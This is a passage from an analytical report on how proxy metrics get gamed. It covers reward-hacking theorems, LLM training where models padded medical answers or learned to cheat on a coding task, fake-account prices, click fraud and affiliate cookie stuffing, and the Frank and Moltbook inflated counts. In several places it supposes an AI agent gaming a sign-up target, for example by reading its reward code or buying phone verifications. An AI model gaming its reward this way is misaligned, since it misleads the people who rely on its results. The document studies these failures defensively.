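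Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best mix has 5 of each, for a total value of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no amount can fall below zero, the agent ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. This raises the proxy from 10 to 14.1 but lowers the total value from 20 to 14.1.

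A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. With a growth target, the omitted attributes might be the support staff's time and the firm's reputation. An agent has limited time and authority, so the theorems don't reliably predict what it will do in a month. But they show that continued optimisation can turn an early gain for the principal into a loss.

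Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to have the agent leave unchanged every attribute the proxy omits. A suitable proxy then rises only when the principal's true utility rises. A firm could hold its support budget fixed, but it can't do the same for attributes it hasn't thought of. The second is for the principal to revise the proxy regularly to include whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement only if the agent changes the world slowly enough between revisions and does not waste resources.

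### Can a proxy be impossible to hack?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a principal can optimise a proxy without this risk. They call a proxy hackable if some change in the agent's behaviour would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a set of clean rooms that scores higher than another is never worth less to the owner.

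This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it switches from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic 90% of the time. The proxy rises from 0 to 0.9 and the true value falls from 1 to 0.9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can vary the probabilities of its actions freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or if either one is the same for all behaviours. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

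For a finite list of behaviours that are not all equivalent, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, though it may ignore some differences that matter to the principal. This theorem applies to a firm choosing among fifty finished agents, but not to training, which adjusts an agent's probabilities continuously. It doesn't give the firm a practical way to find the proxy, because the proof constructs it from the true reward, which the firm cannot measure.

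The definition is very strict, because a single pair of behaviours that the proxy ranks wrongly makes it hackable, even if no agent would ever discover them. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some existing behaviour, and counts optimisation as hacking only if it leaves the true reward lower than that behaviour did. For a firm, the agent would be hacking only if it did worse than the firm's previous marketing. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy meets this standard.

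### All conditions or a weighted sum?

The inequality adds up the costs of all the conditions because it assumes that a unit earns nothing unless it passes every one. A principal could instead give partial credit for each condition. Suppose the principal splits the $10 into four credits of $2.50, for signing up, verifying a phone number, staying active and paying. At the costs in the table, a fake can earn the first three credits, worth $7.50, for $1.50, so it is profitable even though it never makes the payment, which is the condition that matters.

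Different weights can fix this. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule in their model can induce the desired effort, some weighted sum can too. In the example, credits of $0.20, $0.30, $1.00 and $8.50 would leave no profit in faking. But the principal would have to know the cost of faking each condition. If the cost of simulated activity fell from $1.00 to $0.50, a fake that never paid would earn a $0.50 profit. Under an all-must-pass rule, a fake would still cost $11 and earn only $10. Requiring every condition therefore lets the principal be wrong about individual costs.

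*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares the two approaches in training models to answer medical questions. A judge model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum. Training raised Qwen3-4B's score on this type of criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. The trained model's answers were four times as long and included many easy points that earned as much as the difficult decisions. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

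The researchers then grouped the same criteria, without changing their wording, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method, ProRubric, raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The method adds up the scores of several groups, so a model can still make up for failing one group by passing another.

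Requiring each sign-up to pass every test changes which improvements raise an agent's score most. Suppose 90% of an agent's sign-ups pass the retention test, 90% pass the refund test and only 10% pass the consent test, and the results are independent. If a sign-up counts only when it passes all three, a small increase in the consent rate raises the score nine times as much as the same increase in the retention rate (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, against 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). If the score is an equally weighted sum of the three rates, both increases raise it by the same amount.

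ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. In an experiment before training, adding a needless high-risk medical test to an answer raised the reward by 0.3 points under the weighted sum. The same addition lowered the reward by 1.4 points with grouping alone and by 5.8 with ProRubric. A growth target could have a similar clause that disqualifies any sign-up from an unsolicited mass mailing.

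The medical result does not apply to every task. In writing and dialogue, both judge models preferred answers from models trained on a weighted sum to those from the untrained model. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), the difference also depended on the task. The paper combined a correctness check with a score from a second model, the discriminator, by either adding or multiplying them. Multiplying works like an all-must-pass rule, since a zero on either part makes the reward zero. The choice mattered little for fixing bugs but a lot for a coding task called countdown, where cheating was easy to learn and easy for the discriminator to detect. When the scores were added, the model could still earn a reward for cheating.

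Requiring every test to be passed can stop an agent from learning, because it learns nothing from rewards that are always zero. If sign-ups must pass five independent tests, each with a 30% pass rate, only about one in 400 earns any reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends rewarding good behaviour only when the answer is correct, which stopped a model from gaining reward by getting worse. But it warns that this fails when almost no answers are correct, and suggests starting with worked examples, partial credit or easier tasks.

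*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines the two approaches. An answer gets no reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. A weighted sum then ranks the remaining answers. A growth target could treat consent and refunds as essential and give more credit the longer a user stays. The agent could still favour whatever is easiest within the graded part, but only for users who had agreed to join and were not owed a refund.

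## Can a count be limited to real people?

Consent and retention both presuppose a person, so a principal who uses either condition must first check that each account has a person behind it and that nobody is counted twice. A website can't observe this directly, so it checks for something that people usually have and scripts usually lack, such as a working email address, the ability to read distorted letters, or a phone number. All of these are for sale, and their market prices show how much each check adds to the cost of a fake user. The cost inequality in the previous section used an invented number for this amount.

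### What fake accounts cost

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 121,000 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers between 2012 and 2013, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents, and sellers filled 70% of the orders within a day. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand and those without one cost $30, so email confirmation added less than 2 cents per account. When Twitter demanded a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, sellers failed 92% of the time but kept trying. Phone verification raised asking prices more. Sellers advertised Facebook accounts at 10 cents without it and at 45 cents to $1.50 with it, although the researchers did not buy any to check that they worked.

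The sellers also stockpiled accounts, and many advertised their accounts' age. Half of the purchased accounts were at least 31 days old on the day of sale, and Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of those that stayed dormant. A retention test that checked only whether an account still existed on day 30 would therefore have excluded few of them.

Twitter then used the purchased accounts to identify several million others from the same sellers and suspended about 95% of the sellers' accounts. Of the next 14,067 accounts that the researchers bought, 90% had already been suspended by the time they arrived. At 4 cents each, and without free replacements, this would have raised the cost of a working account tenfold, to about 40 cents. Two weeks later, the share suspended on arrival had fallen to 54%, which would have lowered the cost to about 9 cents.

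Google had a similar experience with phone checks. For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (2014) bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts over ten months. The study's slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues), give prices of 8.5 to 50 cents per account. Google disabled 68% of the first batch within a month, so a buyer needed about three accounts for each one that lasted that long. When sellers found free internet phone numbers, the market price of accounts fell by 30–40%. It recovered only after Google restricted numbers from the carriers that sellers abused most. The researchers suggest watching the black-market price, since a fall is an early warning that a defence is failing.

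*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced a daily index of more recent prices, covering 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The index tracks what vendors charge to receive a platform's text-message code for a buyer. The table compares average prices for the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, with the $10 credit per sign-up in the previous section's example.

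| Country of the phone number | Average price | Share of a $10 credit |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 49.3% |
| Australia | $3.24 | 32.4% |
| United States | $0.26 | 2.6% |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 1.0% |
| Russia | $0.08 | 0.8% |

At the US price, a phone check takes away almost none of the $10 an agent earns from a fake sign-up. The check would be enough by itself to deter fakes only if a sign-up earned less than about 26 cents. In Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, it would take away about half of the $10. But if a firm accepts numbers from any country, an agent can use the cheapest ones.

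A platform can raise the price of a fake account by being stricter about which phone numbers it accepts. The Jerusalem Post reports that a US number costs about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the index's creators, thinks the difference may reflect stricter vetting. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the gap came from virtual numbers, which many platforms have learned to block, while a physical SIM looks like any other customer's. A high price does not always indicate a good check, because demand also affects prices. In the month before national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp.

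A check also drives away some real users. Suppose winning a real user costs $6 and 5% of real users give up when a site asks for a phone number. The firm loses about 30 cents per real user, which is more than the 26 cents the check costs someone faking a US user.

### Real people without real interest

Some services sell engagement from accounts that belong to real people. DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues (2018), in *Following Their Footsteps*, studied five that promised Instagram users more followers and likes. Customers gave the services their passwords, and the services acted from their accounts. Three followed or liked strangers' accounts, hoping the strangers would do the same in return, and about 10–16% of follows brought a follow back. The other two ran collusion networks, in which customers' accounts liked and followed one another.

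One collusion network had just over a million customers in 90 days. Only about 5% of them paid, but the researchers estimated its revenue at more than $880,000 a month. A typical plan cost $20 a month for 250 to 500 likes on every new photo. More than 24,000 customers had also paid a one-off $15 to stop the network from using their accounts to like other people's photos.

Nearly all of these accounts would pass a test for real people, because each has an owner with a phone, a history and ordinary activity. Yet a like from a collusion network is no evidence of the photo's appeal, because the account's owner never chose to give it. A follow-back is at least a person's own decision, though it may be only a courtesy. An agent with a sign-up target could produce the same kind of user by arranging for firms to join one another's products. Advertisers have a related problem with invalid clicks,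 some of which come from real people who have no interest in the product.

Instagram let the researchers compare two responses to this activity. In the first, Instagram blocked follows above a daily threshold as they happened. The services noticed at once and cut their activity to just below the threshold. In the second, Instagram let the follows through and removed them a day later. The services did not react, even when this applied to 90% of their customers. Blocking did some damage in the long run. After a few months of blocked likes, the big collusion network listed everything as "out of stock". But other services moved their likes to parts of the internet that the block did not reach.

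A principal could accept every sign-up and exclude the suspicious ones from the count later, so that nobody learns right away which test a fake failed. This should work better against outside sellers of fakes than against an agent in training, because excluding a fake lowers the agent's reward, and training will adjust the agent in response.

US law now prohibits part of this trade. A Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans fake reviews, including AI-generated reviews by people who do not exist. It also bans buying or selling fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers, likes and views. This second ban applies when the buyer or seller knew or should have known that the indicators were fake, and they misrepresent someone's importance for a commercial purpose. Indicators are fake if they come from bots, hijacked accounts or anything else that does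 not reflect a real person's opinions or experiences. Likes from a collusion network probably count as fake, even though the accounts are real.

The maximum civil penalty was $51,744 per violation when the rule took effect. A penalty of that size deters a violation that gains $10, even if the chance of paying it is only about one in 5,000. But the firm pays it, so an AI agent has no reason to consider it unless the firm includes it in the agent's instructions or reward. The ban on fake indicators also covers only figures that the public uses to judge influence, so it does not apply to an agent that pads a sign-up count for its employer's internal dashboard.

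### Frank and Moltbook

Frank was a start-up that helped American students apply for financial aid. In 2021 its founder, Charlie Javice, told JPMorgan Chase that Frank had 4.25 million users, and defined a user as someone who had signed up and whose name, email address and phone number Frank held. The true number was about 300,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Startup CEO Charlie Javice Sentenced To 85 Months In Prison* (2025). When the bank asked for proof, Javice asked Frank's director of engineering to generate an artificial list of users. Fortune (2025) reports that the director refused, so Javice paid an outside data scientist $18,000 to do it. Javice gave the list to an independent company, which confirmed to the bank that the list had more than 4.25 million rows.

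JPMorgan then bought Frank for $175 million, or about $41 per claimed user. Each invented user had cost less than half a cent. The definition of a user was reasonably strict, but the check only counted rows in a file, so it could not show whether anyone listed had signed up.

Javice and Olivier Amar, Frank's chief growth officer, also bought data on 4.5 million real students for $105,000, about 2.3 cents each. After JPMorgan bought Frank, its staff asked for the customer list, and Javice gave them the purchased data instead. The bank emailed 400,000 of the supposed customers, and about 70% of the messages bounced. A test that checked only whether the customers were real people could have passed these students, even though they had not chosen to join Frank. A jury convicted both executives in March 2025, and the court sentenced Javice to 85 months in prison.

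Moltbook's count was inflated in a different way, and it isn't clear that anyone lied. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, launched in January 2026 and reported 1.5 million registered agents within days. The security firm Wiz found an exposed database that listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site did not limit the rate of registrations, so anyone could create millions of agents with a short script. The site also couldn't tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person posting through a script.

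People may have good reasons to run several agents, so 1.5 million could be an accurate count of agents, but it is a misleading measure of how many people had adopted the site. Counting only active agents would have removed most of the excess, since *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 agents, 12% of those registered, had ever posted or commented. That would still leave about eleven active agents for each owner that Wiz found.

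Even the number of owners may be higher than the number of real people. Each owner signed up with an account on X, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that 30.9% of 18,651 of these accounts had no followers. This suggests that people created some of them just for Moltbook, although many real people have no followers either. The same paper found that 31% of the 22,020 agents it first observed had names that came in batches, such as a base name followed by a series of numbers.

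In March 2026 Meta agreed to buy Moltbook. The Decoder quotes a Meta executive who valued it as a registry of agents "verified and tethered to human owners". Such a link would let a firm count owners instead of agents, if the owners are real and distinct. It would not show whether a human or an agent is posting. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), using data through late March, could not determine whether any given agent was autonomous or operated by a human.

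### What AI makes cheaper

AI probably lowers the cost of imitating a person's activity more than the cost of passing an identity check. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index cites a 2022/2023 report in which €10 bought 10,000 fake likes but only 200 fake comments. Comments cost fifty times as much as likes, presumably in part because somebody had to write text that suited the post. Language models now write such text very cheaply. Roozenbeek observes that bots can adapt their messages to seem more human, and the Cambridge team points to a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Neither observation measures how far the price of a convincing comment has fallen.

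The slides on Google accounts list human CAPTCHA solvers at 70 cents per thousand puzzles, so AI could save a faker very little on a step that was already cheap. A phone number still requires a SIM card or an account with a carrier, and better text doesn't make either cheaper. The growth measures most vulnerable to faking are therefore early signs of interest that software can imitate, such as completing a profile or sending a first message. An AI agent with a budget could also buy phone verifications.

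### Which fakes the test stops

Suppose a firm sends a code to each new user's phone, counts each phone number only once, and has an outside company keep the record of who replied. The table shows how these measures would affect the kinds of fake user described above.

| Kind of fake | Does the phone check stop it? |
|---|---|
| Invented rows in a database | Yes, unless the agent can alter the outside record |
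| Purchased data about real people | Yes, because those people would have to reply |
| Accounts created in bulk | Only if the credit is lower than the price of a number, from about $0.08 to $4.93 |
| Many accounts for one person | Only if each extra number costs more than the credit |
| Real people trading engagement | No |

The check works best against the cheapest fakes, which cost Frank 2.3 cents or less per user. A firm that pays $10 per sign-up needs a further check against accounts created in bulk, and it can inexpensively contact a random sample of users. Only about 7% of Frank's claimed users were real, so calls to 50 of them would have reached three or four people who had joined. A firm can call its own users, though a bank may not be free to call another company's customers before buying it.

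Detecting a smaller fraud takes a larger sample. If 5% of sign-ups are fake, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The caller then has to recognise it, which is difficult. Many real people don't answer calls from strangers, and a seller with a rack of SIM cards can arrange for someone to pick up. A member of a collusion network would pass even a careful call, because they are a real person who did open the account.

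## What happened when advertisers paid for later events than clicks?

A principal can wait for an event that costs more to fake, such as a purchase, instead of checking whether each user is a real person. Online advertisers have tried this. They want customers, but at first mostly paid for views of their advertisements, later for clicks, and in some programmes only for sales. The information systems researcher Alexander Tuzhilin describes these three payment methods in *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report* (2006).

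| Payment | The advertiser pays when | Who gains from a false click |
|---|---|---|
| Per impression | The advertisement appears on a page | Nobody directly, because cheating requires false views |
| Per click | Someone clicks on it | The website showing it, the search engine, and rival advertisers |
| Per action | The visitor buys something or takes another agreed step | Anyone who can use the click to claim a later purchase |

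Google sold advertisements per impression from 2000 and moved to payment per click in February 2002. *Online Advertising Fraud* points out that an advertiser paying per impression may have to trust the website's or ad network's count completely. A click brings a visitor to the advertiser's own site and suggests some interest, but a false click costs the advertiser more than a false view. If a click costs $1 and one view in a hundred leads to a click, a view is worth one cent. Cheating the advertiser out of $1 million then takes a million false clicks or 100 million false views, according to *Click Fraud Resistant Methods for Learning Click-Through Rates* (Immorlica, Jain and colleagues, 2005).

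From March 2003, Google shared click revenue with websites that displayed its advertisements, so website owners could earn money by clicking on the advertisements themselves. Advertisers could also gain by clicking on a rival's advertisements. If an accounting firm pays $10 a click and has a budget of $100 a day, ten false clicks remove its advertisement until the next day, and a competitor can take its position at a lower price. Tuzhilin considered dishonest websites the more serious problem for Google.

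### When prices adjust to fake clicks

In 2006 Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, suggested that advertisers would lower their bids as they noticed bad clicks, so there was "a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen". *Click Fraud* (Wilbur and Zhu, 2009) works out when this would be true. In its basic model, two advertisers bid for one position. The higher bidder wins, pays the other's bid for each click, and decides how many clicks it is willing to buy.

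If both advertisers know what share of clicks will be fake, they reduce their bids by that share and nobody is worse off. Suppose 100 real customers click and the losing bidder values each of them at $1. Without fraud, the winner pays the losing bid of $1 for each click, or $100 in total. If there are also 25 fake clicks, 20% of the total is fake, so the losing bid falls to 80 cents. The winner pays for 125 clicks at 80 cents, which is still $100.

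When the advertisers don't know how much fraud to expect, its effect on the search engine's revenue depends on how closely they compete. If both would gain about the same from the position, the winner makes little profit and limits its budget in case fraud is high. The search engine then earns less, so it has good reason to fight fraud. But if one advertiser values the position much more than its rival does, as a hotel chain might when people search for its name, it keeps paying rather than lose the position. The search engine can then earn more because of the fraud. Wilbur and Zhu therefore suggest that a neutral third party audit search engines' detection methods.

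Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya (2008), in *An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks*, are more optimistic about search engines. Their model focuses on the websites that supply the clicks, which a search engine wants to reward for honest traffic. They conclude that better filtering benefits search engines, websites and advertisers, so search engines have an incentive to invest in it. Both models could be right about different markets, since Wilbur and Zhu find an incentive to tolerate fraud only under some conditions.

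Adjusting the price protects the buyer's budget, but cheating can still be profitable. A buyer who knows that 20% of sign-ups are fake could cut the credit for each sign-up from $10 to $8 and pay the right total. An agent whose fakes cost $1.50 each would still make $6.50 on every one, while an honest agent would get $2 less for every real user.

Wilbur and Zhu find a related problem among websites that are paid a share of advertising revenue instead of a fixed amount per click. Revenue sharing should discourage a website from faking clicks, because fakes lower the price that advertisers bid. But if thousands of websites share one price, the fakes on any single site barely change it. They propose that advertisers bid separately for each site. A principal could similarly base each agent's discount on an audit of that agent's own sign-ups.

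The right price also depends on how strict the checks are. *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence*, published recently in *Management Science*, models an ad network that chooses how strictly to detect fraud and how much to pay websites. As detection and faking techniques improve, the network should become stricter, but it may also have to pay more. This is probably because strict filters also reject some honest traffic, which lowers honest websites' income. A firm that adds conditions to a growth target may similarly have to raise the credit for each qualified user to keep honest work worthwhile. The model also shows that laws meant to reduce the number of malicious websites can fail to reduce fraudulent traffic.

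### Why Google could not define an invalid click

In his report, Tuzhilin assessed whether Google was making reasonable efforts against invalid clicks. Google paid $90 million in July 2006 to settle the lawsuit the report is named after. Tuzhilin visited the company three times, interviewed more than a dozen employees and read internal documents. He concluded that the efforts were reasonable, although he depended on Google for nearly all his information.

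One of Tuzhilin's main examples is the double-click. Older versions of Windows often required two clicks to open something, so some people also double-clicked on advertisements out of habit. If the second click comes a quarter of a second after the first, the person has had no time to reconsider whether to buy. He calls such a click invalid but not fraudulent, because nobody meant any harm. A second click ten seconds later might come from someone who is comparing products and wants another look. The cutoff for invalid clicks has to lie between these two times, but the user's intentions don't determine whether it should be 0.5, 1 or 1.1 seconds.

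Google had always filtered out the third and later clicks, but it charged for the second until March 2005. Its managers discussed the cost of ending that charge beforehand, and ending it reduced revenue noticeably. Tuzhilin found no other case of financial considerations influencing the filters, but he could not see why Google had taken so long to change this one.

Google's definitions of an invalid click referred to the click's purpose. One version described a click generated artificially, only to create a charge, with no possibility of a sale. A click that leads to a purchase is clearly valid, and a website owner's click on an advertisement on their own site is clearly invalid. But someone might click again on an advertisement they remember, just to be sure, without caring that the advertiser pays again, and a computer log does not record that state of mind. Tuzhilin concluded that no procedure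 could apply a definition based on purpose to every click.

Google instead used operational definitions, which count a click as invalid if a specified procedure identifies it as such. One procedure might reject the second click of every fast double-click. Another might look for unusual behaviour, such as one person clicking on an advertisement 100 times in a week when the normal number is four.

Google could not calculate how often its filters were wrong because it did not know which clicks were truly invalid. Tuzhilin dismissed published fraud rates as guesses for the same reason. Wilbur and Zhu cite one such estimate, from an industry group, the Click Fraud Network, that 16.2% of paid clicks on search engines in the third quarter of 2007 may have been fraudulent.

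It can still be possible to estimate a rate when individual clicks are uncertain. Tuzhilin thought that Google could estimate its error rates by classifying a sample of clicks, but Google's staff thought it would be extremely difficult to do this without bias. *Measuring, fingerprinting and catching click-spam in ad networks*, a later thesis, proposes a way for advertisers to measure the click-spam rate on their own advertisements and tests it with data from ten ad networks.

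Without error rates, Tuzhilin had to rely on indirect evidence. For example, when Google added a new filter, other filters had already caught all but 2–3% of the clicks it identified. This could mean that few invalid clicks remained, or that all the filters missed the same sophisticated fakes.

Clicks by AI agents are another unclear case. Google's definition of invalid clicks included those made by robots and automated tools, but an AI agent shopping for someone might click on an advertisement and then buy the product. A rule based on who clicked would reject that click, while a rule based on whether a sale was possible would accept it. A firm that counts sign-ups needs to make the same decision about an account that an AI agent opens at its user's request.

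### Published rules and secret rules

If a search engine publishes its operational definitions of invalid clicks, cheats can design clicks that narrowly pass them, but if it keeps them secret, advertisers cannot check or dispute their bills. Tuzhilin calls this dilemma part of the "Fundamental Problem" of paying per click. Google gave advertisers the number of invalid clicks per day but refused to tell them how it had classified any particular click. Tuzhilin suggests that search engines could build trust over time or that independent auditors could examine advertisers' click records. He considers both only partial solutions, because an auditor has no workable definition of an invalid click either.

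Keeping an ad network's rules secret also gives limited protection. The click-spam thesis identifies twenty attack patterns that ad networks could easily detect. When its author carried out these attacks, no network stopped all of them. The experiments showed that an outsider can work out a network's secret rules.

An AI agent that can read the code that calculates its reward is like a cheat who knows the filters. If the code counts a user as retained after three logins in 30 days, the agent can arrange exactly three. Hiding the code may help with a finished agent, but it helps less during training, because the agent can learn from its rewards which attempts passed. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to notice that the rule rejects real users. A reasonable compromise is to publish what counts as a user but not which accounts an auditor will examine.

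Some rules resist fraud even when everyone knows them. Immorlica and colleagues study an auction in which an advertisement's price per click falls as its estimated click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click, rises. A false click therefore costs the advertiser money at once but lowers the price of later clicks. With the right method of estimating the rate, the two effects cancel.

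In the simplest such method, the estimated click rate is one divided by the number of views since the previous click, so the price of each click is proportional to that number of views. At one cent per view, a real click after 100 views costs $1. If somebody makes a false click after 40 views, the advertiser pays 40 cents for it. The real click then comes 60 views later and costs 60 cents, so the total is still $1.

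Immorlica and colleagues prove a general version for methods that weight past views only by how many clicks have followed them. Over a long enough period, false clicks cannot noticeably raise the average payment per view, even if the attacker knows the method and every future click. Averaging over a fixed number of recent views leaves the advertiser vulnerable. The proof assumes that there is one advertising position, the same advertiser keeps winning it, and the competing bid stays the same.

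The method is safe from fake clicks because the total bill now depends on the number of views instead of the number of clicks. A cheat can still raise the bill with fake views, although each costs the advertiser only a cent. A firm could similarly make fake sign-ups worthless by basing an agent's total reward on revenue, but it would then have to check that the revenue is real.

### Paying only for purchases

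When Tuzhilin wrote his report, some analysts expected payment per action to replace payment per click because it seemed less open to fraud. Affiliate marketing already worked this way. An affiliate is a website owner who links to a shop and earns a commission, perhaps $5 or 10% of the price, if a visitor clicks the link and buys something. The shop recognises the visitor by a cookie, a small piece of data that the link places on the visitor's computer. Edelman and Brandi (2015), in *Risk, Information, and Incentives in Online Affiliate Marketing*, recall that *The Economist* called the method "the holy grail of online advertising".

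Faking a purchase usually costs more than the commission, although two brothers got around this by placing orders they knew a shop would cancel. Most dishonest affiliates instead look for people who are about to buy anyway. One method is to register a misspelling of a shop's web address and send anyone who mistypes it to the shop through an affiliate link. Another is to install software that redirects people through an affiliate link when they visit a shop's website. In cookie stuffing, a web page places an affiliate's cookie for a shop on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking a link. If the visitor later buys from that shop, the affiliate gets the commission.

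The largest known case involved Shawn Hogan, who ran a network that placed banner advertisements on other people's websites. eBay paid affiliates up to $35 for each new user who registered and bid on an item within 30 days, plus up to 75% of its own revenue from a referred user's purchases in the first week. According to the indictment, Hogan's code made visitors' computers request eBay's home page in the background to obtain eBay's cookie. eBay paid Hogan more than $15 million in 2006 and 2007, more than any other affiliate. It had about 26,000 affiliates, according to Time.

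Cookie stuffing is profitable because a cheat does not need to know who will buy. Suppose one in 10,000 people who receive the cookie would have joined eBay and placed a bid within 30 days anyway. A cheat who placed the cookie on ten million computers would then earn $35,000 at the full rate, at almost no cost per computer.

eBay's condition was much stricter than a simple count of sign-ups, but it did not stop this form of credit-taking. The new users really did register and bid, and the only false information was about who had brought them.

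Hogan also took steps to avoid discovery. Edelman's *Affiliate Fraud Litigation Index* (2025) summarises allegations that the code placed only one cookie on each computer, so that investigators could not reproduce the effect, and avoided users near the headquarters of eBay and of Commission Junction, which tracked eBay's affiliates. Hogan pleaded guilty in 2012 and was sentenced to five months in prison in 2014.

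Prosecutors and eBay alleged that Hogan's referrals were worthless because all the users would have come anyway. Hogan maintained that the network also showed tens of millions of eBay advertisements a day, some of which could have attracted customers. The loss was also hard to measure in the case of Brian Dunning, eBay's second-largest affiliate. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Laguna Niguel Man Receives Fifteen-Month Prison Term For Defrauding eBay* (2014), Dunning's company received about $5.2 million in commissions, but the two sides agreed for sentencing purposes that only $200,000 to $400,000 (4% to 8%) came from the fraud. Measuring the true share would take an experiment, like the one eBay later ran on its search advertisements.

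Uber had a similar dispute over sign-ups. In a 2019 lawsuit over $70 million, it alleged that advertising companies had claimed commissions on people who were going to sign up anyway. The parties settled in 2021. Few such disputes reach court. *eBay Cracks Down on Cookie Stuffing* (Goldman, 2008) explains that shops usually cancel unpaid commissions and write off those already paid, so paying in arrears limits their losses.

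### Who should do the measuring?

Commission Junction tracked the transactions of eBay's affiliates, but its internal correspondence shows that it learned about the cookie stuffing from an eBay complaint, not from its own investigations. It also earned more when affiliates did. Its public price list once listed a fee of $30 per $100 of commission. At that rate, it would earn $4.5 million in fees on $15 million in commissions, although eBay may have negotiated different terms.

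To study how such incentives affect fraud, Edelman and Brandi checked all 4,523 merchants on the three largest US affiliate networks in early 2012. Their software imitated people browsing the web and loaded more than two million pages. It recorded 18,264 instances of cheating by 4,815 affiliates against 2,446 merchants. There may have been fewer than 4,815 separate affiliates, because one of the paper's tables counts an affiliate once for each merchant it targeted. There was probably much more fraud, since Edelman and Brandi estimate that such a brief search finds at most a tenth of it.

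They then compared three ways of managing affiliates. Some merchants used their own staff, who usually received a salary. Others hired a specialist firm for a flat fee or a percentage of spending. A third group left management to the affiliate network, which charged one percentage for management and another for tracking. In an example with fees of 20% for management and 30% for tracking, an extra $1 in commissions earns the specialist 20 cents and the network 50 cents. The network also has the best information, because it can see each affiliate's activity across all its merchants.

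Outside managers did better than in-house staff against clear violations. Programmes run by networks had less redirecting software than those run in-house, and programmes run by specialist firms had less cookie stuffing. In-house staff did better than networks against borderline practices, mainly misspelled web addresses. These were by far the most common kind of cheating, so network-run programmes had more fraud overall than in-house programmes, while those run by specialist firms had about as much.

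Edelman and Brandi attribute the pattern to information and incentives. Clear violations are mainly hard to find, and a network's data help it find them. A network that misses an obvious fraud also risks losing the client who discovers it, as Commission Junction lost eBay. The main obstacle to stopping a borderline practice is the network's reluctance to give up the income from it, and the client is less likely to leave if the network allows it.

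The evidence is stronger for borderline practices than for clear violations. When Edelman and Brandi combined both kinds of clear violation, the networks' advantage was only weakly significant, and it was no longer significant after they adjusted for differences such as the merchant's line of business. The result for borderline practices remained strong, but it depends on their view that these practices harm merchants, which some people in the industry dispute. Merchants also chose their own managers, so other differences between merchants could explain part of the pattern, though Edelman and Brandi found little sign that merchants chose with fraud in mind.

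A firm with a growth target should therefore avoid tying the pay of whoever checks its users to how many pass. Employing the checker in-house is not enough, since some of the in-house managers were promised a bonus if the affiliate programme grew. The buyer may not be neutral either, because an advertiser who pays per sale has a reason to hide sales, as Wilbur and Zhu point out. Google required advertisers in its 2007 trial of payment per action to use its tracking software. An independent checker with a flat fee and access to the original logs would have much of a network's information without the network's incentive to approve everything. A checker paid for each fake user found would instead gain by rejecting real ones.

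A language model that checks sign-ups doesn't receive a fee, but a growth team can introduce the same bias by choosing whichever model approves the most users.

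## Does requiring consent stop unwanted sign-ups?

Even a checker with no stake in the result needs evidence, and for consent this is usually a log entry, such as one showing that someone using a certain account clicked "I agree" at 14:02 on 3 March. If the agent cannot edit the log, the entry proves that a device sent the click. If the firm also keeps a copy of the page, it can prove what was on the screen. It still can't prove informed agreement, because the entry would be the same whether or not the person read the terms. It also can't show whether the person would confirm the agreement if asked a week later.

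Consent requires informed agreement, and a click on "I agree" is only a proxy for that. If a principal counts clicks, an agent that controls the sign-up page can raise the count by redesigning the page, even if no more users understand what they are agreeing to.

### How page design changes the number of clicks

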